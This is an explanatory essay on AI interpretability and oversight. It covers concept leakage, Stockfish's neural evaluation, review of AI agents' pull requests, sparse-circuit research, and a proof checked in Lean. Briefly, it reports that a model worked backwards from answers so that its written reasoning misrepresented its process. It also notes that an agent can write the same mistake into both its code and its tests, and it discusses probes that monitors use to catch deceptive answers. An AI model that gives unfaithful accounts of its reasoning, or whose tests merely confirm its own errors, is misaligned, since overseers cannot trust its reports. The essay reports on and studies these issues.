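A doctor who notices that the model has missed a bone spur can correct that value and get a new grade. These models were about as accurate as ordinary networks, and their intermediate results were intended to be readable. But *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) examined which parts of an image the concepts depended on and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image.

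Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that a named value can contain information that its name does not describe. They trained one network to judge whether a picture of a handwritten digit showed a 4 and whether it showed a 5. They then trained a second network to use those two values to decide whether the digit was odd or even. None of the pictures showed a 4 or a 5, so the correct answer to both questions was always no and could not help the second network. With equal numbers of odd and even digits, that network should have been right 50 per cent of the time, but it was right 69 per cent of the time.

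This happened because the first network passed on probabilities instead of a yes or no. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 2 does, so it may get a slightly higher value for "is this a 4?", and the second network can learn from such differences. The researchers had trained the first network before the second, so the first could not have adapted to the odd-or-even task. Separate training, as in the flower prototype, therefore doesn't guarantee that a value carries only the information its name suggests.

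Training the parts together can make the leak much larger. In another of the group's experiments, the right answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had named concepts for only the first two. Half the time, those two numbers have different signs, and someone who knows only those signs has to guess the answer. A network given the true signs scored 0.875 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The jointly trained model scored 0.999, so its two named values must also have carried information about the third number.

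One remedy is to round every value to yes or no before passing it on. This should remove the leak in the digits experiment, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can reveal more about the data than one might expect. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses the idea from information theory of a "minimal" value, which contains only information about the thing it represents. Better training data can also help. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) found that models can link concepts to the right parts of an image if the concepts do not always occur together in the training data. The flower prototype did well here because its petal network learned from single petals on a black background.

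*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues for allowing some leakage, because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. A model that has to identify reptiles will do badly if nobody put "scales" on its list, unless the information gets through some other way. The paper also recommends training the model so that it still gives the right answer when a person corrects its concepts.

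This is a good argument if the concepts are mainly meant to let a doctor correct the model. It is less helpful to an investigator reading a log, who cannot tell how much of a decision came from the named concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that an incomplete list can never fully explain a decision, with or without leaks. That is true, but if nothing leaks, the investigator at least knows that the second network used only the listed concepts.

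### How Stockfish lost its written rules

Segerie and Gédéon's most impressive precedent for readable AI is Stockfish, a free chess program far stronger than any human player. It contained no neural network before 2020. Segerie and Gédéon calculate that it gained more than 700 points on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines. But Stockfish's developers had replaced a large part of that code with a network by the time the two published their proposal.

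A chess program of this kind has a search, which looks ahead, and an evaluation, which judges the positions that the search reaches. Let *V<sub>d</sub>*(*p*) be the value of position *p* to the player whose turn it is, looking *d* moves ahead and counting each player's moves separately. If move *m* leads to position *p<sub>m</sub>*, the basic rule is

$$V_0(p) = \text{evaluation}(p), \qquad V_d(p) = \max_m \left[-V_{d-1}(p_m)\right]$$

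The minus sign is there because a good position for one player is bad for the other. Stockfish's developers estimate that searching every possibility would reach only 8 to 10 moves ahead. The program therefore has written rules for abandoning unpromising moves and looking further along important ones, such as checks. When it searches 50 moves deep, it considers about 1.5 moves per turn on average, out of the 20 to 40 usually available.

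The original evaluation was also written code. Experts turned chess concepts into formulas, and the developers tuned them by playing large numbers of test games. A much simplified version might look like this:

```
score = 1.0 * (my_pawns - their_pawns)
      + 3.0 * (my_knights - their_knights)
      - 0.5 * my_isolated_pawns
```

A reader can see why this program would not trade a knight for two pawns. She can also remove the line about isolated pawns and see how its play changes.

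In August 2020 the developers added a small neural network that did the same job. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation*, it learned from millions of positions that the program had evaluated by looking some way ahead. Most moves change only a few of the network's inputs, so the program can update part of the calculation instead of repeating all of it. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Stockfish NNUE* reports that the developers soon combined the two methods, using the network when the players had roughly equal material and the written rules otherwise. The combination was up to 10 per cent faster and gained another 20 points.

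The network roughly halved the speed of the search, as *Stockfish NNUE* notes, but its judgements were good enough to more than make up for that. In 60,000 test games against the version with written rules, it won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. Counting a draw as half a win, it scored 63 per cent. The Elo scale relates a difference of Δ points to the stronger player's expected score:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

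A score of 63 per cent corresponds to a lead of about 93 Elo points. Doggers reported in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* that Stockfish 12, the first official release with the network, was about 130 points stronger than its predecessor.

The developers kept the written rules for three more years, hoping they would suggest new inputs for the network or improvements to the search, but Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation* records that this "did not materialize". In the summer of 2023 they deleted the rules, about a quarter of the program's code, which weakened the program by roughly 2 points. By then the written evaluation was about 250 points weaker than the network, according to Stockfish's *Syzygy tablebases*. With that gap, the version with the network would be expected to score 81 per cent against the other.

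Some users objected. In a forum thread, *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, one wrote that the old evaluation had about a dozen factors that matched how people think about chess, and that players could turn each one on or off. He compared the network to a sum of thousands of factors whose identities and weights are unknown.

A score of 1.0 on Stockfish's display used to mean an advantage worth one pawn. The network's scores were much less closely tied to the pieces on the board, so the developers redefined 1.0 as a 50 per cent chance of winning. Anyone can check the new definition against the results of games, but players can't learn from it what is good about a position.

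The network has since taken over more of the evaluation. Stockfish 16.1, the first release without written evaluation rules, added a second, smaller network to evaluate positions that were nearly decided. Stockfish 19 dropped the smaller network and gained up to 44 points over version 18. Its developers train the main network on hundreds of billions of positions scored by Leela, another chess network.

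The search is still conventional software, which makes Stockfish a hybrid system. A programmer can log the moves the search examined and the best reply it found to each, and can find the rule that made it abandon a line of play. But she can trace why it rated one final position above another only as far as the scores the network gave them.

Stockfish's search is not easy to predict, even though its code is readable. Its rules for skipping moves sometimes make it miss a short checkmate that a simpler program would find. The developers typically need tens of thousands of games to measure the effect of a change, much as Anthropic would need thousands of runs to notice a small decline in Claude's performance.

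Stockfish is strong evidence that people give up readable rules when a network performs better and performance is all that counts. But chess is an extreme case, because success is easy to measure, nobody has a right to an explanation, and a lost game does no harm. Stockfish already played better than any human with the discarded rules, and a lender or a hospital might accept that standard if it could read the rules. People also wrote those rules by hand, so Stockfish's history doesn't show whether a current AI model could write better ones.

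Segerie and Gédéon regard this as the main uncertainty in their plan. To argue that it might be possible, they estimate how much code it would take to represent a person's knowledge. Someone who learned one concept a minute for 20 years would know about 10 million concepts. At ten lines of code each, that is 100 million lines, which they say is about the size of macOS.

### Who reads the code

No one could read 100 million lines of code, so a system of that size would depend on reviewers reading each change as it arrived. Programmers already receive many pull requests from AI agents, and researchers have begun to measure how carefully programmers check them.

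*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in fairly popular projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It found no recorded review for 61 per cent of them. Only other AI tools had reviewed 59 per cent of the rest. A person therefore took part in reviewing about 16 per cent of all the pull requests.

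In projects that had pull requests from both people and agents, however, Duma and colleagues found that a person took part in reviewing about 30 per cent of agents' changes and 31 per cent of people's. People's code often goes without review too, but the person who wrote it has normally thought it through, while an agent's unreviewed code may have had no human reader. About a quarter of people's comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, compared with less than 2 per cent of their comments on other people's changes.

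Reviewers seem to decide what to read partly by how risky it looks. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) looked at projects that merge some changes without review. On average across these projects, 69 per cent of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 41 per cent of their reorganisations of existing code and 25 per cent of their bug fixes. For people's changes, the figure was between 8 and 14 per cent for every type. Because these rates are averages over projects, they are not directly comparable with Duma's. The study also found that the unreviewed share of agents' changes was falling.

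Skipping the tests can be risky, even though a bad test cannot break the program for its users. Tests often serve as the specification in practice, as Kroll pointed out. If an agent misunderstands a task, it can write the same mistake into both the code and the test, and the test will pass.

When people do review an agent's code, it may take them more effort. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. Yet *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects accept agents' pull requests faster on average, perhaps because the requests are smaller and more focused. Some open-source projects have responded with rules. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), these rules generally allow AI assistance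 but require contributors to disclose it and require a person to be involved and accountable.

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that has largely given up human code review. The team built a product of about a million lines in five months without writing any of the code by hand. Three engineers, later seven, directed agents that produced around 1,500 pull requests. People may review these but do not have to, and other agents do most of the checking.

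A million lines in 1,500 pull requests is an average of about 670 lines each. Each engineer was responsible for 3.5 pull requests a day, or about 2,300 lines. Reading them at, say, 300 lines an hour would have taken nearly eight hours, a full working day.

The team arranged the code to be legible to the agents first, and accepts that it does not always suit human tastes. It kept some firm limits, such as a fixed order of layers, which conventional checking programs enforce by rejecting code that depends on a layer it should not use. The engineers spent every Friday cleaning up poor code until they had agents do that too. Lopopolo writes that nobody yet knows whether such a program will stay coherent over several years.

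Even a careful reader misses things. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and professional developers solve one small programming task by themselves and another with a language model. The researchers then planted faults in both programs, and in a third that the participants had never seen, and asked the participants to find them.

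| Code | Faults found | Estimated time per fault |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds |
| Written with the model | 80% | 41.6 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds |

Directing a model gave people some understanding of the code, though less than writing it themselves. It also cut the average programming time from nearly 25 minutes to under 15, which is a good trade-off for a task this small. The last row is more relevant to an outsider, or to a reviewer who receives an agent's pull request. The participants missed a third of the faults in one short piece of code even though, unlike real reviewers, they knew it contained some.

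### Code arranged for a reader

If people can read only a small part of a program, it helps if that part determines most of what users see. Meng and Jackson (2025) aim for this in *What You See Is What It Does*. They divide a program into "concepts", each of which does one job that a user would recognise, such as handling passwords or comments. (These are unrelated to the concepts in a bottleneck model.) No concept may refer to another, so short rules called synchronizations make all the connections, in the form "when this happens, do that".

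In ordinary programs, the code for one feature is often scattered. Jackson says in MIT EECS's *MIT researchers propose a new model for legible, modular software* that someone who wants to understand how "sharing" works may have to look in three or four places. He and Meng examined a few existing versions of a standard demonstration program, a blogging website, and found that none had a separate part for marking articles as favourites. That code was inside the parts for articles or users.

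They built the server side of the same website twice, first by hand and then with a language model. They showed the model only one concept at a time, so it could not make one concept depend on another. It wrote almost all the concepts correctly on the first attempt, but needed several attempts to write the rules that connect them.

One fault shows how the pattern helps with debugging. If a visitor tried to register with an unacceptable password, the website refused. When she tried again with a better one, it replied that her username already existed. In simplified form, the rules were:

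```
when  a visitor asks to register    then  create the user
when  creating the user succeeds    then  set the password
```

The software records every action together with the rule that triggered it. Meng and Jackson looked up the failed request, collected the rules involved and gave them to a language model, which found that the website created the user before it checked the password. The repair changed one rule and added two:

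```
when  a visitor asks to register    then  check the password
when  the password is acceptable    then  create the user
when  the password is unacceptable  then  report the error
when  creating the user succeeds    then  set the password
```

A reviewer can understand this change without opening the code for users or passwords. Meng and Jackson acknowledge that having so many small rules makes it harder to see at a glance everything that a single request will set off. They have not yet compared their version systematically with the existing ones, and a blogging website is small compared with OpenAI's million lines.

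Readers also find it hard to notice a missing rule. The model's first set of rules did not stop people from deleting other people's comments. The demonstration program's standard tests do not cover this, and Meng and Jackson found the gap by running extra tests. The record of actions would have listed such a deletion as a normal event, correctly labelled with the rule that allowed it. A mathematical proof could have exposed the gap without anyone reading the code, but only if someone had thought to include the missing rule in the specification.

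## Reading the network itself: safety inspection methods and sparse networks

A reviewer can follow Meng and Jackson's rules because the rules are code. Engineers who keep a neural component in a system need another way to inspect it. They could try methods from ISO 26262, the car industry's standard on dangerous malfunctions in electronics and software, which includes 83 methods for software alone. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) examined which of these still work for a trained network.

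### Which inspection methods survive

The table gives their verdict on the main methods for checking a single component.

| Method | What engineers do with code | With a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Walk-through, inspection | Read it, alone or together | Works only if people can read the network |
| Static analysis | Examine it with a tool, without running it | Needs adapting; a solver can check some properties |
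| Control-flow and data-flow analysis | Trace the order of steps and the movement of values | Made for code; a similar analysis may be possible |
| Formal verification | Prove that it meets its specification | Early research, and only for a partial specification |
| Requirements-based testing | Derive tests from the specification | Works as far as the specification goes |
| Coverage testing | Measure which lines and branches the tests have run | Needs adapting, for example by counting active neurons |
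| Interface and resource tests | Check its connections, memory use and speed | Works unchanged |
| Fault injection | Damage it on purpose and watch the result | Works, by changing weights at random |
| Back-to-back testing | Compare it with the design model behind it | Does not apply |

Many of the other methods are rules for writing clear code, such as never using one variable name for two things. These have no obvious meaning for a network. An earlier paper, *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017), sorted the 34 techniques for single components by whether they could be used on networks. About 40 per cent, roughly 14, did not apply at all, and the rest could be used unchanged or with adaptation.

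Salay and Czarnecki identify two obstacles to using the standard's methods on neural networks. People cannot read a network, and there is usually no complete specification for its job. A pedestrian detector normally faces both obstacles, since nobody can write down exactly what counts as a pedestrian. They calculated the effect of each obstacle, giving double weight to methods that the standard highly recommends. If a network has a full specification but is unreadable, engineers can still use 97 per cent of the testing methods but only 26 per cent of the verification methods, which include reading and proof. If it is readable but has no full specification, they can use about half of each.

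Even where a test method for conventional software also applies to neural networks, a failed test means something different. Under ISO 26262, every failed test of a program is serious, because engineers can fix any software error they know about. A good network still gets some test pictures wrong, and its developers normally accept that.

### What engineers can do instead

Salay and Czarnecki would require engineers to justify using a neural network. If a safety requirement can be fully specified, they think engineers should write conventional software to meet it. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" can't be fully specified, but engineers can often use "detect obstacles within 10 metres" instead, which can be, because every pedestrian is an obstacle. Uber's car in Tempe detected an object in good time but misclassified it.

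Where a network is unavoidable, they propose partial specifications. For example, an object more than eight feet tall is almost certainly not a pedestrian, and a person who moves to another part of the picture is still a person. Conventional code can check some rules like these while the car is driving. They also want written requirements for the training data and an analysis of why each test passed or failed. That analysis requires being able to read the network to some degree, which was the original problem.

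The 2017 paper also recommends that the standard not encourage end-to-end networks. Even if researchers found distinct units inside such a network, retraining it on slightly different data could rearrange them arbitrarily.

Both assessments predate ISO/PAS 8800, a car standard for AI. The equivalent aviation standard is still unfinished. Aviation certifiers traditionally trace each line of code back to a requirement, but a network has no such lines. SAE International and its European counterpart for aviation equipment, EUROCAE, set up a joint committee in 2019. One of its first documents, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, analyses why engineers cannot rely on the existing standards for machine learning. A draft of the new standard, ED-324, went out for comment in August 2025 with a title describing it as a process standard, according to EUROCAE's *Open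 Consultation for ED-324* (2025). Slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) set a publication target of June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026.

European regulators use the term "learning assurance" for evidence that engineers developed a network properly. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a two-year project for the EU's aviation safety agency to find concrete ways of providing this evidence. Learning assurance moves much of the inspection from the finished component to its development, which Kroll would approve of. An auditor could learn a great deal about the data and the training from such evidence, but not why the network classified a pedestrian as a bicycle.

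### A circuit that closes quotation marks

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the network itself readable in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They worked with transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. In an ordinary or "dense" transformer, nearly all the weights are nonzero, so each neuron has a huge number of connections. The researchers trained sparse transformers instead. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, until only about one in 1,000 remained nonzero in the sparsest models.

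They trained these models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations. For each task, a pruning program searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do it. They call this part a circuit. It consists of nodes, such as single neurons, and edges, which are the nonzero weights between them.

In one task, the model has to close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. After `print('hello` it should write `')`, and after `print("hello` it should write `")`. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works in two steps.

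An early layer computes two values for every token. The first, *k*, is positive if the token opens a piece of text with either kind of quotation mark. The second, *v*, is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

A later layer then brings this information to the end of the text. It does so with an attention head, a part of a transformer that combines values from different tokens. The head gives each token *i* a share *a<sub>i</sub>* and adds up the values of *v* in those proportions:

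$$a_i = \frac{e^{q k_i}}{\sum_j e^{q k_j}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

The circuit finds the opening mark and copies its type. At the last token, *q* is a positive constant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *q* is 1, that *k* is 6 for the opening mark and 0 for the two other tokens, and that *v* is −1 for a single mark, +1 for a double mark and 0 for other tokens. If the text opens with a single mark, that mark's share is *e*<sup>6</sup>/(*e*<sup>6</sup> + 2), or 99.5 per cent, so the output is −0.995 and the model writes a single mark. If the text opens with a double mark, the output is +0.995.

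To check that the circuit performs the task, the researchers froze every other node in the network at its average value. The circuit still did the task almost perfectly. When they instead froze only the circuit's nodes, performance fell sharply. They also changed the values of individual nodes by hand to check their descriptions of what those nodes do.

On average across the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted text equally well. But a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as a dense one of similar ability, because chips are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers and can't use most of that speed on a few scattered weights. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. A larger model improves the trade-off, but the researchers have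 not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they do not expect to build a leading model this way.

Reading the circuits was also slow. The researchers chose three that looked simple and analyzed them by hand, which took about a day each. They could only partly explain the one that tracks a variable's type.

### A fault found by reading

Another circuit decides whether to end a list with one closing bracket or, if the list is inside another list, with two. It estimates how deeply the lists are nested by averaging a signal that is high for every opening bracket and low for every other token. If the signal is 1 or 0, the average is

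$$\text{depth signal} = \frac{\text{opening brackets}}{\text{tokens so far}}$$

A later attention head compares the result with a threshold. One opening bracket among 10 tokens gives 0.1 and two give 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 would separate them. But two opening brackets among 40 tokens give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 for the short flat list.

The researchers therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. They also correctly predicted that unmatched brackets in a comment before a flat list would make it write two closing brackets. Long nested lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

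This is the paper's best evidence that the method is useful. Programmers find faults in code by noticing what it will do on an input nobody has tried, and the researchers did the same with a network. They had not designed any of their 20 tasks to reveal this fault.

### Whether the network uses the circuit

Pruning can also produce a circuit that the network does not use. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work with simple English stories and mostly found the same small, readable circuits. Drori then gave the pruning program a nonsense task. For example, the circuit had to continue "when Leo ran home," with "is" and "when Mia ran home," with "when". The model had no reason to have learned this, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he"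 or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

The program chooses which nodes to delete, so it can assemble a mechanism that the full network never had. In another of Drori's tests, a sentence named two people and the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first. The pruning examples always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person. Many of the circuits did this and failed almost completely when both people had the same gender. The full model gave the right word an average probability of 81 per cent in those cases, so it must have been using a different method.

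Drori blames the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training is worthwhile. He set deleted nodes to zero, whereas Gao's group used average values, which he thinks may be more faithful. Using average values would have given him circuits of about 100 nodes for choosing a pronoun. One reader who had seen similar problems suggested deleting random subsets of the other nodes instead of all of them, so that a circuit could not depend on one convenient combination of deletions.

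This criticism is weaker against the bracket circuit than against most others, because the researchers used the circuit to predict that the full, unpruned model would fail on long lists, and it did. Their prediction probably would not have held if the circuit were only a product of pruning.

### One weight at a time

Tests like these cover only behaviour that someone has chosen to study. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) instead sampled nonzero weights and tried to describe when each one matters. They set a weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions of those places as short Python functions. For example, a function might return true only after a word such as "called" or "shouted".

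To score a description *f*, they removed the weight everywhere except where *f* was true. If *L*<sub>0</sub> is the model's normal prediction error, *L*<sub>∅</sub> its error without the weight, and *L<sub>f</sub>* its error with the weight restored only where *f* is true, then

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}$$

Suppose the error is normally 2.000, rises to 2.010 when the weight is removed, and falls to 2.002 when the weight is restored only where *f* is true. The description then accounts for 80 per cent of the weight's effect. To pass, a description had to account for at least 75 per cent of the effect, and restoring the weight only where *f* was false had to recover no more than 25 per cent. The description also had to be true of at most half the text and keep working on text that was not used to write it.

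By this standard, 15 per cent of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model had a reliable description, compared with 0.4 per cent in Pythia-70m, a small dense model. In a fairer comparison, between a sparse and a dense model with the same design and training stories, the figures were 9.6 and 1.5 per cent. Sparse training clearly helps, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no reliable short description. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

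### Neurons with one main job

The most optimistic claim about large models came in October 2026 from Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company. He now thinks researchers mostly misread the evidence for superposition, a long-standing hypothesis he helped propose, which holds that dense networks pack unrelated ideas into the same neurons. For example, one neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata looked at the pictures again and concluded that it detects V shapes.

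thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes his preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model. It counted neuron poles, meaning the positive and negative sides of a neuron's response. Cammarata estimated that about 90 per cent had one main job, 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. He reports similar results for Kimi K3, which is far larger. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* contrasts this with a 2023 project at OpenAI that judged only about 2 per cent of neurons readable, but the two figures do not measure the same thing.

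Whether a neuron does one job depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He sees this as one idea being extended. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, finds the definition too loose and thinks several of the examples still mix different meanings. The technical paper that might settle this had not appeared when the audit became public.

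The 90 per cent and 0.4 per cent figures differ partly because the researchers counted different things. A neuron has thousands of weights, and it can have a clear main job even if few of those weights do. Pythia-70m is also tiny, and Cammarata finds that neurons in bigger models have narrower jobs. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also tested whether their descriptions could predict the effect of a change on new text, which is much harder than testing whether a person can name a common theme.

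Researchers often train extra networks, called sparse autoencoders, to break a model's activity into more readable pieces. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that circuits built from ordinary neurons can be as compact as circuits built from these pieces, which gives some independent support for studying neurons directly.

Even correct labels for every neuron would not explain how a model uses them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that many behaviours come from components interacting across layers, which separate descriptions of the components leave out. Gaps in the labels also add up. If nobody understands 3 per cent of the neurons, a behaviour that involves 200 neurons spread evenly over the network will almost certainly depend on some of them.

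*Circuit Tracing* describes how Anthropic's researchers replace part of a network with a more readable approximation, then trace the interactions that lead to an answer on a single prompt. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They found that the model can choose a rhyming word before writing the line that leads up to it. In some maths problems, it starts from the answer it is supposed to reach and works backwards to steps that fit, so the written working does not show how it got there. But according to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, the method captures only a fraction of the computation, and analysing a short prompt takes a few hours of human effort.

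Cammarata's 90 per cent is a share of neurons, and the circuits cover chosen tasks or prompts, so none of these figures measures how much of a large model's behaviour researchers can explain. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) still finds a substantial gap between explaining a behaviour in a small model and explaining planning or deception in a leading one.

### A complete map or a set of tools

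Cammarata thinks it may be easier to understand a whole network than only the parts people care about. As in a crossword, each answer restricts its neighbours, so the work should get easier as researchers understand more of the network. He doubts that researchers can find something as vague as deception by searching for it among neurons they don't otherwise understand. He says it is highly speculative that this approach could soon give people most of what they need.

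*The Beauty of Something Grown* (Ball, 2026) expresses the same hope but describes the field as very far from a solution. It also quotes Chris Olah's worry that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter", a much gloomier view than his hope of recovering something like source code.

Other researchers have stopped waiting for a complete map. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes an earlier attempt to make one from combinations of neurons, which had disappointed people by 2025. Different teams got different maps of the same model. A combination that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to unrelated text. Lie detectors built on the maps generally did no better than simpler methods. Researchers now use a mixture of techniques, some of them very simple. To build a linear probe, for example,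 they average a model's activity over many texts about cats and use the result to detect cats in other texts, without learning how the model uses that activity.

Gao's group would like to build readable models as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, to learn which patterns to look for in bigger ones. Alternatively, they could train a sparse counterpart of a leading model on one narrow but important subject, such as deception. They admit that capable models may do complex things in ways that no simple description fits.

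A complete map would need automation, since nobody can spend a day on each of millions of circuits. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 84 circuits, mostly simple ones made for the purpose, and asked them to explain the parts. The agents formed a guess, tested it by changing the circuit, and revised it. Their explanations were often useful, and none of the four underlying models was consistently the best. The agents did not have to find the circuits, which had already been identified.

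How much of a network people need to understand depends on their purpose. A probe that catches most deceptive answers is useful to a monitor even if nobody understands the rest of the network. But explaining most of a network is not enough to promise that it will never do something, because the exception could be in the few per cent that nobody has explained.

### Six questions for a partly readable network

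| Question | What the new methods add |
|---|---|
| Can someone read it? | Small circuits in sparse models, and a rough label for many neurons in large ones |
| Can the system log it? | Names for some of the internal values |
| Can someone replay it? | Nothing; engineers could already do this |
| Can someone test it alone? | A way to isolate a circuit, which may then work differently |
| Can someone bound it? | Predictions of particular failures, but no guarantees |
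| Can someone change it with predictable effect? | Some edits that push an answer in the expected direction |

Sparse networks are easier to read, which also makes walk-throughs feasible, but only for very small tasks. Two engineers could go through the quotation-mark circuit together in an afternoon and agree on what it does. Nobody has yet produced anything they could go through in the same way for a pedestrian detector.

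Interpretable neurons can make logs more useful with relatively little work. If the Tempe car's classifier had contained a neuron that reliably indicated a wheel, investigators could have checked the log to see whether it was active when the label changed to "bicycle". They would still have needed to test whether the classifier used that neuron, for instance by switching it off and rerunning the recording.

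These networks remain furthest from code in how predictably they can be changed. Gao's group trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with a translator between them at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. A second edit, meant to make it write a colon instead of starting a new line, had a weaker effect. Even in a sparse network, an edit can affect more than its target. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. An engineer who changed one of those components would also have to find out what the other 32 connections do.

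## A mathematician, a model and a proof checker: the Riemann hypothesis

Engineers don't need to understand a neural network as well if conventional software can check everything it produces. In November 2026, mathematicians accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on this basis. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had found it with Claude. He released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Nobody had read the whole proof, and Alpöge said he had not mastered all of it.

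The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function. When *s* is greater than 1,

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

and mathematicians have a standard way of extending the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann proposed that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly ½. If so, the number of primes up to a given size can never stray far from its expected value.

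### Who did what

The argument builds on a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a counterpart of the hypothesis in an easier setting, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Stepanov's method counts points by means of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counting a repeated zero as often as it repeats. If someone can build one that has a zero repeated *m* times at each of *N* points, then

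$$mN \le d, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N \le \frac{d}{m}$$

A polynomial of degree 100 allows up to 100 points if no zero repeats, but at most 20 if every zero repeats five times. However, the method uses calculus to detect repeated zeros, and calculus has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers.

Alpöge had an idea from a simpler problem for a substitute, and steered the work towards a setting where it might apply. The substitute was a long chain of transformations called theta lifts, and Claude suggested its length. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) dates the work from 6 October to 16 November.

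Little else about the collaboration is on record. Claude compiled the timeline. Alpöge took his descriptions of the parts he knew least from a machine-written summary, and warned that they might make no sense. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that his announcement did not state which version of Claude he had used. Antena 3's *Un matematician spune că a rezolvat cu AI unul dintre marile mistere*, which draws on The Washington Post, adds that it was unclear how much Alpöge and Claude had each contributed and how much computing the work took. Such gaps would hold up a car crash investigation, but they do not affect whether a proof is correct, because anyone can check it without knowing where it came from.

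### What a proof checker does

Here is a complete theorem in Lean. It concerns the ten-line lending rule, which accepts an applicant only if her debt is at most half her income:

```
theorem debt_below_income (income debt : Nat)
    (h : debt + debt ≤ income) : debt ≤ income :=
  Nat.le_trans (Nat.le_add_right debt debt) h
```

The first two lines are the statement that, for any whole numbers `income` and `debt`, if twice the debt is at most the income (an assumption named `h`), then the debt is at most the income.

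The last line is the proof. `Nat.le_add_right` is a library theorem that a number is never larger than itself plus another, which here gives debt ≤ debt + debt. `Nat.le_trans` joins two such facts if the first ends where the second begins. The first fact ends with debt + debt and `h` begins with it, so together they give debt ≤ income. This matches the statement, so Lean accepts the proof. If someone swaps the two facts, the first ends with income and the second begins with debt, so Lean rejects the proof.

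Like the seL4 proof, these three lines cover every possible case, not just the ones someone has tested.

Lean does this in two stages, which Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* compares to bookkeeping and auditing. A large program translates what the author wrote, shortcuts included, into very small logical steps. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks those steps. If the large program makes a mistake, the kernel should reject the result, so only the kernel has to be trustworthy, whether the author is a professor, a beginner or a neural network.

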